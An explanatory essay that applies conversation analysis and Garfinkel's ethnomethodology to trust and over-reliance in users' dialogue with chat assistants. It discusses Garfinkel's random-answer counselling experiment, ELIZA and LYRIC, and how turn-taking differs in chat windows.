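# Conversation analysis of trust and over-reliance in dialogue with chat assistants

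## Ethnomethodology, conversation analysis and chat assistants

Conversation analysis is the close study of recorded interaction, turn by turn. A few American sociologists developed it in the 1960s and 1970s, using recordings of people talking to each other to study how they manage ordinary exchanges such as asking a question and getting an answer. Researchers have since applied it to telephone systems, robots, voice assistants and, most recently, chat assistants. A chat assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, in which a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a text) answers a user in typed or spoken dialogue. Someone who asks one for a filing deadline or a drug dose gets a fluent answer that may be wrong. They might then copy it out, ask where it comes from or say it can't be right. The record of the exchange shows what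 the user does next, but not what the user believed or whether the answer was correct.

Conversation analysis grew out of ethnomethodology, which Harold Garfinkel founded in the 1950s. The "methods" in the name are those of the people under study. Ten Have (2005) describes the field as an inquiry into how members of a group keep social life orderly and intelligible to one another. In a bakery queue, for example, customers stand so that a newcomer can see where it ends, without anyone announcing it, and they object if someone walks straight to the counter. Garfinkel asked how people create this order in the moment, in a way that each of them can recognise. A rulebook does not answer that question, as vom Lehn (2017) illustrates with basketball in *Ethnomethodology*. Playing is what makes a ball game basketball, and the rules become relevant when players turn to them, for instance to penalise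 a move.

Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff had studied under Erving Goffman, who treated face-to-face interaction as a subject for sociology in its own right. According to *Conversation Analysis* (Hoey and Kendrick, 2018), Sacks, Schegloff and Gail Jefferson combined the study of interaction with Garfinkel's interest in people's own methods. Their working assumption was that talk is orderly down to its small details and that participants hold each other to that order. For example, one norm is that only one party speaks at a time. Someone who whispers to a neighbour while a third person is talking technically breaks this norm, but also acknowledges it, because whispering marks them as not the current speaker.

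### The basic vocabulary

A *turn* is one party's stretch of talk, up to the point where another takes over. "Is the chemist open on Sunday?" and a bare "Mm" are both turns. An *adjacency pair* is two linked turns, the first of which makes the second expected, such as "Is the chemist open on Sunday?" and "Until noon." The link is stronger than habit, because if no answer comes, the asker may remark on its absence ("Did you hear me?") and the other party may have to explain it. A *sequence* is a run of turns that forms one course of action, often a pair with further pairs inside it or attached to it. For example, the second speaker may ask "The one on the square?" and wait for a "Yes" before saying "Until noon," and all four turns belong to one sequence.

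In conversation analysis, *preference* refers to a structural bias rather than to what speakers want. Some responses come quickly and plainly, while others come late, softened or explained. Someone accepting a dinner invitation might say "Love to" at once, while someone declining might pause and then say "Oh, that's kind, but my sister's visiting." Gaps between turns average 200 to 300 milliseconds, according to figures that Hoey and Kendrick cite, so half a second of silence may already signal trouble.

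*Progressivity* is the tendency of participants to keep an activity moving rather than stop to fix trouble. For example, a guest asks her host for the name of a restaurant, he hesitates, and his wife supplies it. In *A preference for progressivity in interaction*, Stivers and Robinson (2006) examined questions addressed to one person when others are present. They identified a preference for an answer over any other kind of response, and a preference for the person asked to be the one who responds. When the two conflict, getting an answer takes priority.

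*Repair* covers the practices by which parties deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The speaker may fix the trouble unprompted ("It's on Tues-, Wednesday"), or the listener may point it out and leave the speaker to fix it ("Which Anna?"). In *third-position repair*, the first speaker corrects a misunderstanding revealed by the other's reply ("No, I meant the bank by the river"). Repair interrupts progressivity. According to the EMCA Wiki, the field's shared bibliography and reference site, the current activity pauses until the parties have dealt with the trouble.

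*Accountability* is the expectation that a speaker's action can be understood and, if questioned, explained by that speaker. A dinner guest who puts on her coat during the main course will be asked "Where are you off to?" and expected to explain. Garfinkel's concept covers more than blame. In a phrase quoted by vom Lehn, he describes accountable actions as "observable and reportable", which applies to every action, including those nobody questions.

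To apply this vocabulary, analysts use the *next-turn proof procedure*, which treats a speaker's next turn as evidence of how that speaker understood the turn before. If A says "It's cold in here" and B apologises and closes the window, B has treated the remark as a complaint. A's following turn shows whether A lets that understanding stand.

In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) present the procedure of using the next turn to check how the previous one was understood as a by-product of turn-taking. Anyone who may have to speak next must listen to the current turn, if only to find out whether it selects them, and what they then say shows how they understood it. This display is primarily for the other party, who can correct the understanding, but the analyst can also use it as evidence. A page of literature offers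 no such check because it doesn't include a reader's response. The argument assumes *mutual orientation*, meaning that each party attends to the other's understanding and expects the same in return, which may not hold when one party is a chat assistant.

### How an analyst works

Conversation analysis begins with a recording of an interaction that would have happened without the research. This excludes talk that a researcher has imagined, recalled, staged or provoked, as Hoey and Raymond explain in *Managing Conversation Analysis Data*. Field notes lose detail, and people's intuitions about how they talk often conflict with how they actually talk. According to Hoey and Kendrick, doctoral theses in the field have used 10 to 50 hours of recordings. Chat software logs typed conversations automatically, though a log lacks much of what a video would show.

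The analyst then transcribes the talk using conventions that Jefferson devised, which mark silences to the tenth of a second, the points where voices overlap, breaths, laughter, stretched sounds and changes of pace. The transcript includes all these details because the analyst cannot know beforehand which of them the participants were using to make sense of each other.

Hoey and Kendrick follow one small finding, which started from a single case, through the later stages. Three friends were discussing television, and Clara asked the other two whether they had seen the American version of a British comedy, *The Inbetweeners*. The question calls for a yes or a no, but Amelia said the programme was awful. Bobby, overlapping her, said no. Clara then agreed that it was bad. By the next-turn proof procedure, Amelia had understood the question as an invitation to give an opinion, and Clara's agreement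 suggested that she had understood correctly. Asking people whether they have seen something may therefore be a regular way of inviting their opinion of it.

One case cannot settle that, so they built a collection. Searching their transcripts for "have you seen" produced more examples, including one about poker chips. A text search misses the same question asked in other words, and it cannot find a response that was never given. A question about whether anyone had ever had fried green tomatoes unfolded in the same way as Clara's, so they widened the description from seeing to experience in general. The collection reached 27 cases. Schegloff once suggested that 60 are enough, and published studies have used both more and fewer. Clayman (2024), in *Working with Collections in Conversation Analysis*, calls such collections modest by the standards of survey research but substantial compared with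 observational fieldwork.

Boundary cases resemble the phenomenon being studied, but the analyst leaves them out and has to give a principled reason for doing so. In one, a mother asked her daughter whether she had ever heard the expression "clothes horse", and no verdict on the expression followed. She had asked in the middle of a repair, to clear up a phrase her daughter had not understood. Hoey and Kendrick therefore restricted the practice to questions that open a new course of action. In another, no verdict followed "Did you see BBC Breakfast this morning?" That question was about one occasion, and no question in the collection that named a particular time was followed by a verdict.

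A deviant case is stronger evidence because the participants themselves treat the departure from the pattern as a departure. Molly asked Hannah whether she had seen a mutual friend. Hannah said nothing for 0.4 seconds, and Molly added "recently", which turned a question about experience in general into one about the past few days. Hoey and Kendrick suggest, only as a plausible reading, that Molly heard the silence as a sign of trouble and repaired her question by switching from one of their two types to the other. If this is right, the speakers themselves use the distinction, and it is more than a regularity in the analyst's data.

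Conversation analysts count late in their research, if at all. Schegloff and others have argued that researchers who count a phenomenon before they understand it may be counting the wrong thing. Statistics can still correct qualitative findings. In 1977, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks observed that listeners delay before they initiate repair on someone else's talk. Kendrick later timed this delay and found that the most common gap was about 700 milliseconds, compared with 300 for responses to yes/no questions. He also found that one type of repair, the outright correction of another speaker, came without delay, contrary to the 1977 paper.

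Conversation analysts study an interaction as it unfolds, so their procedure does not call for a questionnaire. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, contrasts this with studies of human-computer interaction, which often ask people afterwards how they perceived a system. *Everything Counts* (2025), a study of people talking with voice agents, applies the same principle to the variables a survey would start from, such as a user's age or attitude towards technology. These may well affect an exchange, but if they do, the effect has to surface somewhere in what the parties do, and the analyst looks for it there. If a user rates her trust in an assistant at six out of seven, the score does not show whether she asked for a source when the assistant gave her a dose for her child. It may also reflect a policy that she wrongly believes she follows.

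Critics have long complained that the method does not try to generalise and cannot deal with anything outside the recorded episode. Mlynář and colleagues note that Schegloff and others have vigorously rebutted much of this criticism, but concede that some of it is accurate. The method also gives up experimental control. Hoey and Kendrick reply that a varied collection of cases partly makes up for this, because an explanation that fits one case, such as a noisy room or an old friendship, is unlikely to fit all of them. That seems a fair defence of claims about how people ask questions, but it would not support claims about how many users check an assistant's answers or why some never do.

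### Trust, reliance and over-reliance

The evidence supports distinguishing three things that people ordinarily conflate. *Trust* is an attitude, a readiness to believe that the assistant's answers are good. *Reliance* is acting on the assistant's output, and *over-reliance* is acting on output that is wrong.

Trust, reliance and over-reliance do not guarantee one another. A man who thinks chat assistants are unreliable may still paste in a formula from one because his spreadsheet is due. A woman who thinks highly of hers may check every citation it gives because her employer insists. If both received the same correct formula and used it, both relied on the assistant, but neither over-relied. If the formula had been wrong, both would have over-relied, even though their conduct and state of mind would have been the same. Identifying over-reliance therefore requires checking the formula itself.

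Conversation analysis therefore captures some of the three better than others. It can show moves towards reliance, as when a user thanks the assistant and asks for the next step, though the act of relying often takes place outside the conversation, at a pharmacy counter or in a tax return. It can show trust only as far as users display it. Garfinkel used the word "trust" in a different sense. His *trust conditions* are the shared rules, competence and good faith that parties must take for granted before interaction makes sense.

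### How a chat assistant produces a turn

When a user sends a message, the product combines it with hidden instructions from the company that runs the service and everything the user and the assistant have written in the conversation so far. From this text, the model computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software selects one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the step until the model generates a signal to stop. On the next turn, the same procedure runs on the longer text. The model does not change between turns, so any continuity in the conversation comes from the text it receives. Many products also let the model generate working notes or search the web before the visible reply, which adds more text to the input. Memory features, which are now common, add notes the product has stored about the user or passages it retrieves from earlier conversations.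 Two people who type the same words may therefore get different answers for reasons that appear in neither transcript.

In *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human*, Diefenbach and Ullrich (2026) argue that talking with these systems is convenient because it feels like human conversation, but that this resemblance also triggers misleading ideas about what the system is. Their paper is a critical reflection on design and does not establish how often users act on such ideas. A conversation analyst would look for where in an exchange a user treats the assistant as knowing, remembering or meaning something, and then examine what follows.

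### A young field of research

Little of the research concerns chat assistants. Mlynář and colleagues searched for studies in English, German and French that applied ethnomethodology or conversation analysis to people's interactions with artificial intelligence, and found 53, published between 1994 and 2022. Of these, 27 concerned robots, 13 voice interfaces, 9 animated on-screen characters, 2 automated vehicles and 2 chatbots.

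The two chatbot studies date from 2016 and 2019, before products based on large language models were widely used. In the later one, a human operator secretly played the machine (a Wizard of Oz set-up). Both studies were carried out under experimental conditions, so the review includes no recordings of people using a chatbot for their own purposes. This is odd, given that researchers in this field value naturally occurring talk, but it was not limited to chatbots. Only 11 of the 53 studies used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers. Mlynář and colleagues made their last search on 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

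Some of the older findings are still relevant to reliance. In the 2016 chatbot study, Corti and Gillespie had people talk with a partner they believed to be either a human or a machine. Those who knew it was a machine initiated repair significantly less often. Fischer and colleagues recorded voice assistants in households and found that when complex trouble arose, users tended to get the interaction moving again without resolving the misunderstanding. Stommel and colleagues recorded people over 70 answering a robot's health survey. When repeating and rephrasing an answer had failed, some changed it to one that would move the robot's script along, so the survey recorded an answer that fit the script better than it reflected their health.

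These systems mostly failed in ways users could see, such as mishearing, stalling or repeating a question. A present-day assistant that gives a wrong date in a well-formed sentence shows no such sign of trouble, so there may be nothing for the user to repair. The older studies give reason to expect that users will prioritize keeping the interaction moving, but they are a weak guide to what users do when an answer is fluent but wrong.

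Mlynář and colleagues predicted that studies of ChatGPT and similar products would follow, and several lines of work have since appeared. *Everything Counts* continues the tradition of detailed work on voice agents. In language education, *Human- versus artificial intelligence-delivered roleplay tasks for assessing interactional competence* (Eguchi, Takizawa and colleagues, 2025) compares how human tutors and an agent that incorporates a large language model built talk together with 75 university students in Japan during English role-plays. *Dialogue Act Patterns in GenAI-Mediated L2 Oral Practice* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines learners practising a second language with a voice chatbot, sorting the talk into types of act and analysing which followed which. This quantitative method is related to conversation analysis but relies on coding where a conversation analyst would examine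 single cases. By 2026 there were enough studies for Waring and Lee, in *Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence*, to assemble a new corpus of them and review their methods and findings. Analysts can learn a good deal from the language-learning studies about how such talk is organised, but less about over-reliance, because the students were practising or being assessed, not asking questions of their own and planning to act on the answers.

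## Garfinkel on trust, random answers and early chatbots

In *A Conception of and Experiments With "Trust"* (1963), Garfinkel defined trust as agreement with the constitutive order of events, meaning the rules that make an activity what it is. Two people playing noughts and crosses trust each other in this sense if each assumes that marks go inside the boxes and that the other assumes this too. They need not like each other or think each other honest.

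In *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, Watson (2009) complains that later sociologists turned this precondition into an attitude that people hold to varying degrees, or into a calculation. James Coleman, for example, treated trust as a calculated risk, in which a person weighs the chance that the other party will prove trustworthy against the possible gain and loss. Suppose a user expects a chat assistant to be right nine times in ten, and that a right answer saves her ten minutes while a wrong one loses her an hour. Her expected saving is nine minutes per question and her expected loss is six, so she goes ahead. Watson objects that such calculations start too late, because nobody has any information to weigh until they have made sense of what the other party is doing. The user has to take the text on her screen as an answer to her question before she can estimate how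 likely it is to be right.

### What each party takes for granted

Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Down*, a study of Garfinkel's archive, set out what the trust conditions contain:

- Both parties are engaged in the same activity and follow the same rules.
- Each treats the other as competent until the other shows otherwise.
- Each assumes that the other assumes all this, and expects the same of them.
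- The rules stretch to cases nobody foresaw, as long as both parties accept the stretch. Garfinkel called this "et cetera".
- Either party may let a doubtful moment go by, since later talk may clear it up. Garfinkel called this "let it pass".

"Et cetera" is the practice of treating an agreement as covering things nobody mentioned. Someone who agrees to feed a neighbour's cat has said nothing about vets, but she will call one if the cat falls ill, and the neighbour would be astonished if she didn't. "Let it pass" is the practice of accepting an unclear remark and waiting for later talk to explain it, as when a colleague mentions "the Henderson business" and you nod without knowing what that is. This saves a great deal of time among people, but it also means that an unclear answer can go unchallenged without anyone having understood it.

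Garfinkel took much of this from the philosopher Alfred Schutz, who held that people in daily life treat things as what they appear to be, and assume that if two of them changed places, each would see roughly what the other sees now. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) had students write an ordinary conversation on the left of a page and what the parties understood they were talking about on the right. He argued that a common understanding cannot be a measured amount of agreement on certain topics, and that every agreement, however specific, carries an unspoken "et cetera" clause. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, describe the trust conditions as a minimum of equality and reciprocity, without which people cannot make sense together.

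To make these assumptions visible, Garfinkel had students break them. In noughts and crosses, a student would put a nought on a line instead of in a box. When a friend mentioned a flat tyre, the student would ask what he meant, and keep asking, as if this were normal. Others tried to bargain in shops with fixed prices. Students also broke the usual assumptions of their own households, and their families could no longer make sense of what was going on. After one student explained, a sister replied, "We're not rats, you know," according to *Researching the Real World*, a teaching site from Quality Research International.

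Watson uses mixed doubles in tennis to show why these breaches disturb people more than bad manners do. The rules allow a man to hit the ball hard at a female opponent, though club players disapprove. If he does it, everyone still knows what happened and can hold it against him. But when a player of noughts and crosses puts a nought on a line, the opponent can't tell whether it was a move at all. Garfinkel came to rely less on games as a model. A game is separate from the rest of life and has a definite set of rules, while a conversation about a flat tyre has no such set.

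### The counselling experiment

Garfinkel first tried giving people random yes-or-no answers in 1946, while teaching in Atlanta. The fullest account, in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (2019), describes a later version. Garfinkel handed out this paper at a conference in 1959, and his editors published it in full sixty years later. He reused the experiment in chapter 3 of *Studies in Ethnomethodology*.

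Garfinkel recruited ten undergraduates by telling them that researchers in the Department of Psychiatry were exploring alternatives to psychotherapy as a way of giving advice on personal problems. Each student met an experimenter who posed as a trainee counsellor, described the background to a serious problem, and then asked yes-or-no questions. The experimenter listened over an intercom in the next room, waited for a standard pause and said "My answer is yes" or "My answer is no". The student then unplugged the microphone so that the counsellor would not hear, recorded comments on the answer, and plugged it back in for the next question. Students were told that most people want to ask at least ten questions. Afterwards, each student summed up the exchange and was interviewed.

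The answers had nothing to do with the questions, because Garfinkel had fixed their order beforehand from a table of random numbers. There were equal numbers of yes and no, and students who asked the same number of questions received the same series. He printed two of the exchanges in full, and the first nine answers each student received were identical. One student was failing at physics and thinking of switching to mathematics. The other was Jewish, had been dating a gentile girl for two months, and thought his father disliked it.

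| | Answer | The physics student's question | The dating student's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Should I change my major? | Should I continue dating her? |
| 2 | Yes | Can I get a physics degree if I must take nuclear physics? | Should I discuss it further with my father? |
| 3 | Yes | Can I improve my study habits? | If he agrees but doesn't seem to mean it, should I still date her? |
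| 4 | Yes | Do I have enough incentive? | Should my mother find out what he really thinks? |
| 5 | No | Can I study successfully at home? | Should I tell the girl about the trouble at home? |
| 6 | No | Should I come to school every evening to study? | If we plan to marry, is it fair to ask her to convert? |
| 7 | Yes | Should I use the campus library? | Should we raise our children in a neutral religion? |
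| 8 | No | Can I develop good enough habits to avoid late nights? | Should we move away from our parents? |
| 9 | No | Do you still believe I can get a physics degree? | Should we tell the children about the difference, or let them think the new religion was always ours? |

The physics student took the first "no" to mean that he should stay in physics, which would require making up his grades and passing a nuclear physics course that he disliked. He next asked whether he could get the degree given that course. He doubted the "yes" because his study habits were horrible, so he asked about those. After three encouraging answers in a row, he turned to practical arrangements and considered home, school and the library as places to work.

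The eighth answer undid this. The student had asked whether he could develop habits good enough to spare him from staying up late with the work undone. He took the "no" to mean that he could not develop proper habits at all, although the third answer had been that he could. He then returned to his second question and asked whether, on this basis, the adviser still believed he could get the degree. When the adviser said no, he asked whether he should quit school, and the adviser said yes. In answer to two more questions, the adviser told him that he would get a commission in the Air Force but no degree in anything.

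By the end he had gathered a coherent piece of advice, which was to leave, take the commission ("but how I don't know") and stop trying to study at home or at school. It no longer included the library. He kept some of his own judgement, since he still thought he would do better in mathematics, which the first answer had ruled out. He even came close to describing what had just happened to him when he remarked that the conversation was about learning to ask yourself questions, give yourself a yes or no, and think out reasons why it might hold.

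By the third answer, the adviser had contradicted himself. He had told the dating student to stop seeing the girl, then to go on seeing her even if his father secretly objected. The student had expected a "no" to the later question, and he supposed that the adviser was "not quite aware of my dad". His ninth question offered two alternatives, and the adviser's "no" did not choose between them. The student agreed with the answer anyway, taking it as advice to tell the children.

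According to Garfinkel, all ten students got through the questions and summed up the advice without difficulty. None of them worked from a prepared list. When answers conflicted, students decided that the adviser had learned more in the meantime, had changed his mind, did not know the problem well enough, or needed the question reworded. They also credited him with ideas that came from their own questions. The physics student asked about coming to school every night after supper, received a "no", and reported that the adviser had told him not to come to school and study.

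Some students suspected a trick, but fewer tested the suspicion. It faded if the answers made good sense, and was least likely to last when they agreed with what the student already thought and preferred to do. When the students learned of the deception, they felt intense chagrin, and all of them were surprised by how much of the advice they had supplied themselves. Most then became more critical of the procedure as a way of giving advice.

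### The documentary method of interpretation

Garfinkel explains all this with the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. A person treats something they see or hear as evidence, or a "document", of an underlying pattern, and uses what they already know of the pattern to interpret that evidence. For example, a new colleague sends you a curt email and you conclude that she is unfriendly. When her next message is just "Thanks", you read it as sarcastic because you already think she is unfriendly, and then count it as further evidence that she is.

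The physics student at first saw a pattern in the answers that suggested he could finish his degree if he organised himself, and he treated the "yes" to his question about the library as evidence of it. After the eighth answer, he saw a pattern that suggested he should leave, and he had to reinterpret the earlier answers to fit it or drop them from his account. The method also works forwards, because a student puzzled by an answer could wait for later ones to clarify it.

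Students who suspected a trick still saw an intentional pattern in the answers, which they took as evidence of the adviser's deceit. They found it very hard to grasp that someone had fixed the answers in advance, without regard to them or their questions.

Garfinkel also claims that, for the students, deciding whether the advice was true was the same task as deciding whether it was normal. They asked in effect whether it was typical and likely, whether it would work, and whether it was the proper thing to do by standards they took the adviser to share. This bears directly on over-reliance, because an answer passes if it is the kind of thing a sensible adviser would say, and plausible errors can pass as easily as correct answers. The 1959 paper is mainly about professional sociologists, who, he argued, make sense of their interviews in the same way. Garfinkel therefore did not regard the students'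 reasoning as a failing of naive people.

### ELIZA and LYRIC

Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA at MIT between 1964 and 1966. A user typed at a terminal, and the program searched the text for keywords that a separate script listed in order of priority. The script also held stock replies and rules for taking the user's sentence apart around a keyword and reassembling it. A manual of the time summed up scriptwriting as telling the computer, "When he says this, you say that." If the user typed "mother" or "father", for example, the program could print a question about their family. If it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on."

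The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who offers little direct advice and encourages the client to keep talking. This role did much to make the program's replies believable, because a reply that would seem strange from a travel agent can seem reasonable from a therapist. Weizenbaum gave the example of telling a psychiatrist that you went for a long boat ride. If he replies "Tell me about boats", you assume that he has a purpose in asking.

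Garfinkel spent 1967 and 1968 at Harvard, where he worked on ELIZA with several of Weizenbaum's collaborators. Eisenmann and colleagues show from a 1966 grant proposal that he had already seen how such programs could help him. The analyst could read the rules that produced the machine's side of an exchange, so anything else that made the exchange intelligible had to come from the user. In a recorded meeting in March 1968, he said that one could state exactly what ELIZA did to change any text. But this did not explain the conversation, because the program furnished only "one half of any part". You had to hear "the other violinist" to understand what ELIZA was doing.

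In 1969, back in Los Angeles, Garfinkel turned to LYRIC, a program written to teach physics and mathematics to college students. He and his student William Korn gave it conversational scripts and tried to make them fail. One of Korn's scripts printed "Your what?" whenever the user typed "my", so a user who confessed to problems with "my mother" would get a ridiculous reply. Two others randomised the program's responses. In one run, Korn answered LYRIC's questions with the words of a Beatles song until the program printed a message saying it had to return control to its supervisor.

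Garfinkel titled another run "Pause: Pausitives". In response to LYRIC's question about what was on his mind, he typed "Uh" and a row of dots. It printed "PLEASE ELABORATE." He typed "Well" and more dots, and it printed "I UNDERSTAND PERFECTLY. TELL ME MORE." When he explained that he was trying to think and needed another minute, it printed "WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT IT?", the same question as one turn before. Finally he typed that he knew what he wanted to say, and paused again. The program responded that its opinion wasn't important, and then printed "MACHINE DOWN".

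Between people, an "uh" usually shows that the speaker is about to say something, and the other person waits. LYRIC treated whatever the user had typed before pressing enter as a finished turn. Its stock phrases assume that the user has said something to elaborate or to feel, and Garfinkel had typed nothing of that kind. Eisenmann and colleagues think the final message meant that the program had crashed or shut itself down, and that Garfinkel wanted this result because it exposed what the user normally contributes. That reading is plausible, though they concede that he never spelled out his purpose. The archive holds fifteen LYRIC runs, which probably ended when a funding application failed. In the runs they describe, the user was an investigator looking for breakdowns, so the runs show how a script breaks but provide little evidence of what an ordinary user would have done with it.

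### Delusion or ordinary competence

Weizenbaum wrote that brief exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He had noticed that some of his office staff wanted to talk to ELIZA alone, even though they knew it was a program. Later writers used the term "ELIZA effect" for the impression of intelligence that such programs create.

A wish for privacy is weak evidence of delusion, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. Eisenmann and colleagues, crediting the sociologist Michael Lynch, raise the related possibility that the machine appealed to users partly because it offered a privacy that institutions have to guarantee in real psychotherapy. Better evidence for Weizenbaum would be a user who did something that made sense only if the program understood, such as expecting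 it to know a fact she had never typed. He was right about some users if several of them did wrongly believe that the program was intelligent and had real insight into their lives.

On Garfinkel's reading, the user answers a question about her family with the same skills she would use whoever asked it, and the exchange becomes meaningful because she takes each reply as a response to what she last typed. She need not have anything wrong with her to do this. The counselling experiment supports this reading. The students falsely believed that the adviser was considering their questions because the experimenters had told them so, and they reasoned competently from that belief.

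This account, in which users make sense of the replies until sense-making fails, fits almost any outcome, since it covers both a user who carries on and one who gives up. To be testable, it has to predict when people will stop, or how much effort they will make and for whom. Garfinkel recognised this, and in his 1966 proposal he suggested varying what users believed about their partner, including whether it was human. Corti and Gillespie later varied this belief and found less repair when users knew their partner was a machine, which suggests that users do not make quite the same effort with every partner that produces turns.

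The two readings conflict less than their advocates suggest, because Weizenbaum's concerns what users believe about the machine and Garfinkel's concerns how they make sense of its replies. One user may know how ELIZA works and still answer its question about her mother, while another may give the same answer and become convinced that it understood her.

They do conflict over whether the analyst should say that users are mistaken. In a 1964 discussion, Erving Goffman said that witches are obviously not real and that sociologists should correct the belief. Garfinkel replied, "You god damn better believe in witches," because he thought the sociologist's job was to explain how people make witches real for one another. Eisenmann and colleagues take the same position on ELIZA's intelligence. This is a sound rule for studying how people reason, and it guards against dismissing users as fools. But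 a study of over-reliance also has to establish whether the output was wrong.

### How much the random answers prove

All ten students in Garfinkel's experiment found advice in random answers. This is good evidence that capable people can find sense in such answers, but it does not show how often they do. The students were undergraduates who had volunteered to discuss a personal problem. Even if they had been a random sample of some population, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with about a quarter of that population finding no advice. Apart from two full exchanges, Garfinkel uses words like "typically" and "many" to describe what the students did.

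Only the experimenter's verdicts were random. The experimenter was also an attentive partner, who waited for each question to end and replied in the form it called for. When the physics student asked "Are you still there?", the experimenter truthfully answered yes. With only two possible verdicts, about half would match whatever a student was leaning towards.

The experiment cannot show that people trust without reason, because a university had falsely told the students that a counsellor would answer to the best of his ability, and they believed it. The therapy setting also matters. A man deciding whether to tell his girlfriend about his father's disapproval cannot look up the answer, and he knows far more about the case than any adviser. Short replies are also normal in therapy. People might have reacted differently to random answers to a factual question, such as whether a mushroom is safe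 to eat.

The claim about satisfaction is the weakest part. Eisenmann and colleagues write that participants in the yes-or-no experiments were often more satisfied with random answers, and they attribute this to the extra work participants put into making sense of them. They give no figures, and the 1959 paper reports neither a measure of satisfaction nor a comparison group that received considered answers, so "more satisfied" has no clear meaning. The dating student did call the answers helpful, but the physics student said that one of his left him "somewhat unhappy". The explanation also oddly implies that, other things being equal, a clear answer should satisfy people less than a vague one. Someone could test that, but for now it is a conjecture.

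### From random answers to relevant ones

Garfinkel's students had to supply nearly all the content of the advice, because "yes" and "no" carried none. A present-day chat assistant, by contrast, usually answers the question and is often right. A user who asks one how to appeal a parking fine gets several paragraphs that she could not have written herself. Garfinkel's experiment therefore can't explain why such answers seem meaningful, which is mostly because they address her question.

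His method of working with ELIZA does not transfer to large language models either. He could set out the program's rules and attribute the rest of the exchange to the user. A large language model has no such script to read, so the analyst can't separate its contribution from the user's as cleanly.

Some of the students' habits of interpretation seem likely to carry over to users of chat assistants, though these experiments cannot show how common they are among those users. Students attributed to the adviser what their own questions had already proposed. Similarly, a user who asks "Is it the gearbox?" and gets a qualified yes may later tell her mechanic that the assistant diagnosed the gearbox. Students also stopped being suspicious when the answers matched what they already preferred. If users do the same, they will be least likely to check the errors that suit them.

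An earlier experiment from Garfinkel's doctoral research suggests that people respond differently when an authority contradicts their judgement. He played recordings of a rude medical-school candidate, then told listeners that an expert had rated the man among the best. Some reinterpreted their first impression to fit the expert's view, while others re-examined their own judgement and also questioned the expert's. Eisenmann and colleagues report that Garfinkel connected this difference with how secure people were in their social position. Researchers could usefully study whether users divide in the same way when an assistant contradicts something they had good reason to believe.

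The students' ways of reconciling contradictions are the hardest to judge. If an assistant tells a user that a form is due on 15 March and ten minutes later says 31 March, she may conclude that the second date applies to her because she mentioned in between that she is self-employed. She may well be right, because assistants do adjust their answers to new details, whereas the students who reasoned like this were always wrong because nothing they said could affect the adviser's answers. She can also look up the date, which the students could not do with advice about a marriage or a career.

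## How turns are exchanged in typed and spoken chat

In conversation, people take turns by rules that give a listener a chance to speak every few seconds. Chat windows and voice assistants use simpler rules. This changes both when a user can point out an error, such as a wrong date, and what she can infer from a silence.

### The rules for conversation

In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson describe turn-taking with two components and a set of rules. The first component is the *turn-constructional unit*, the smallest stretch of talk that can make a complete turn. For English, they list sentences, clauses, phrases and single words. A listener can usually tell from the start of a unit roughly what it will take to finish it. Someone who hears "You'll need to send it by" expects the unit to end after a date. The end of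 a unit is a *transition-relevance place*, where another party may start speaking without seeming to interrupt.

The second component covers how the next speaker gets the turn. The current speaker can select someone, for instance by asking her a question, or a listener can simply start. At each transition-relevance place, the rules apply in this order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone, that person has the right and the obligation to speak next.
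2. If not, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the current speaker may go on, and the rules apply again at the end of the next unit.

A speaker is therefore entitled to only one unit at a time. Anyone who wants to say ten sentences needs the others to pass up nine chances to speak, which is one reason people announce a story before they tell it ("You won't believe what happened at the bank"). Two people often start at once, but one usually drops out, so the overlap is short.

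A formal debate fixes the order and length of turns beforehand. Sacks and colleagues argue that such a system is no longer the turn-taking system of conversation. By that test, typed chat with an assistant also differs from conversation, because the two parties normally alternate, though either can write as much as they like.

### How long people wait

In 2009, Tanya Stivers and colleagues tested part of this model on video recordings of everyday conversation in ten languages. They measured the gap between a yes/no question and its response, which averaged 208 milliseconds according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers had the shortest average gap, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish speakers the longest, at 469. In all ten languages, speakers tended to avoid both overlaps and long gaps, and they answered faster when confirming than when disconfirming.

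Other studies have found averages well below and well above 208 milliseconds. *Human turn-taking development*, a review, cites a study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds. *Expanded transition spaces*, a paper on the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, cites an average of 750 milliseconds across 62 questions and answers. That is far longer than the Danish figure, but the two can't be compared directly because the methods differed.

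A gap of 200 milliseconds is about as short as a person's fastest reaction to an expected signal, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*. *The intersection of turn-taking and repair* reports that planning even one word takes at least 600 milliseconds. Listeners must therefore start preparing a reply while the other person is still talking. They can do this because they can predict where the unit will end. Since listeners can normally answer on time, even a short delay stands out as a sign of trouble.

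### What the chat window changes

In a chat window, the user ends her turn by pressing send. The assistant usually receives nothing until then, so it cannot start replying partway through her message. This lets her ask four questions in one message without interruption. She can also delete a hasty sentence or go to lunch halfway through, and the text she sends need not show that she did either.

In chat with an assistant, the rules for choosing the next speaker reduce to one, which is that every user message selects the assistant, even a "Thanks" to which a person might only nod. Once the assistant has finished, it normally cannot add an afterthought until the user writes again. The user doesn't have to respond to the assistant. If the assistant ends by asking whether the user wants a checklist, the user can ask something else or close the window without being expected to explain. Some products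 loosen this pattern by sending scheduled messages or accepting a new message while the assistant is still working, but an ordinary exchange remains one message and one reply.

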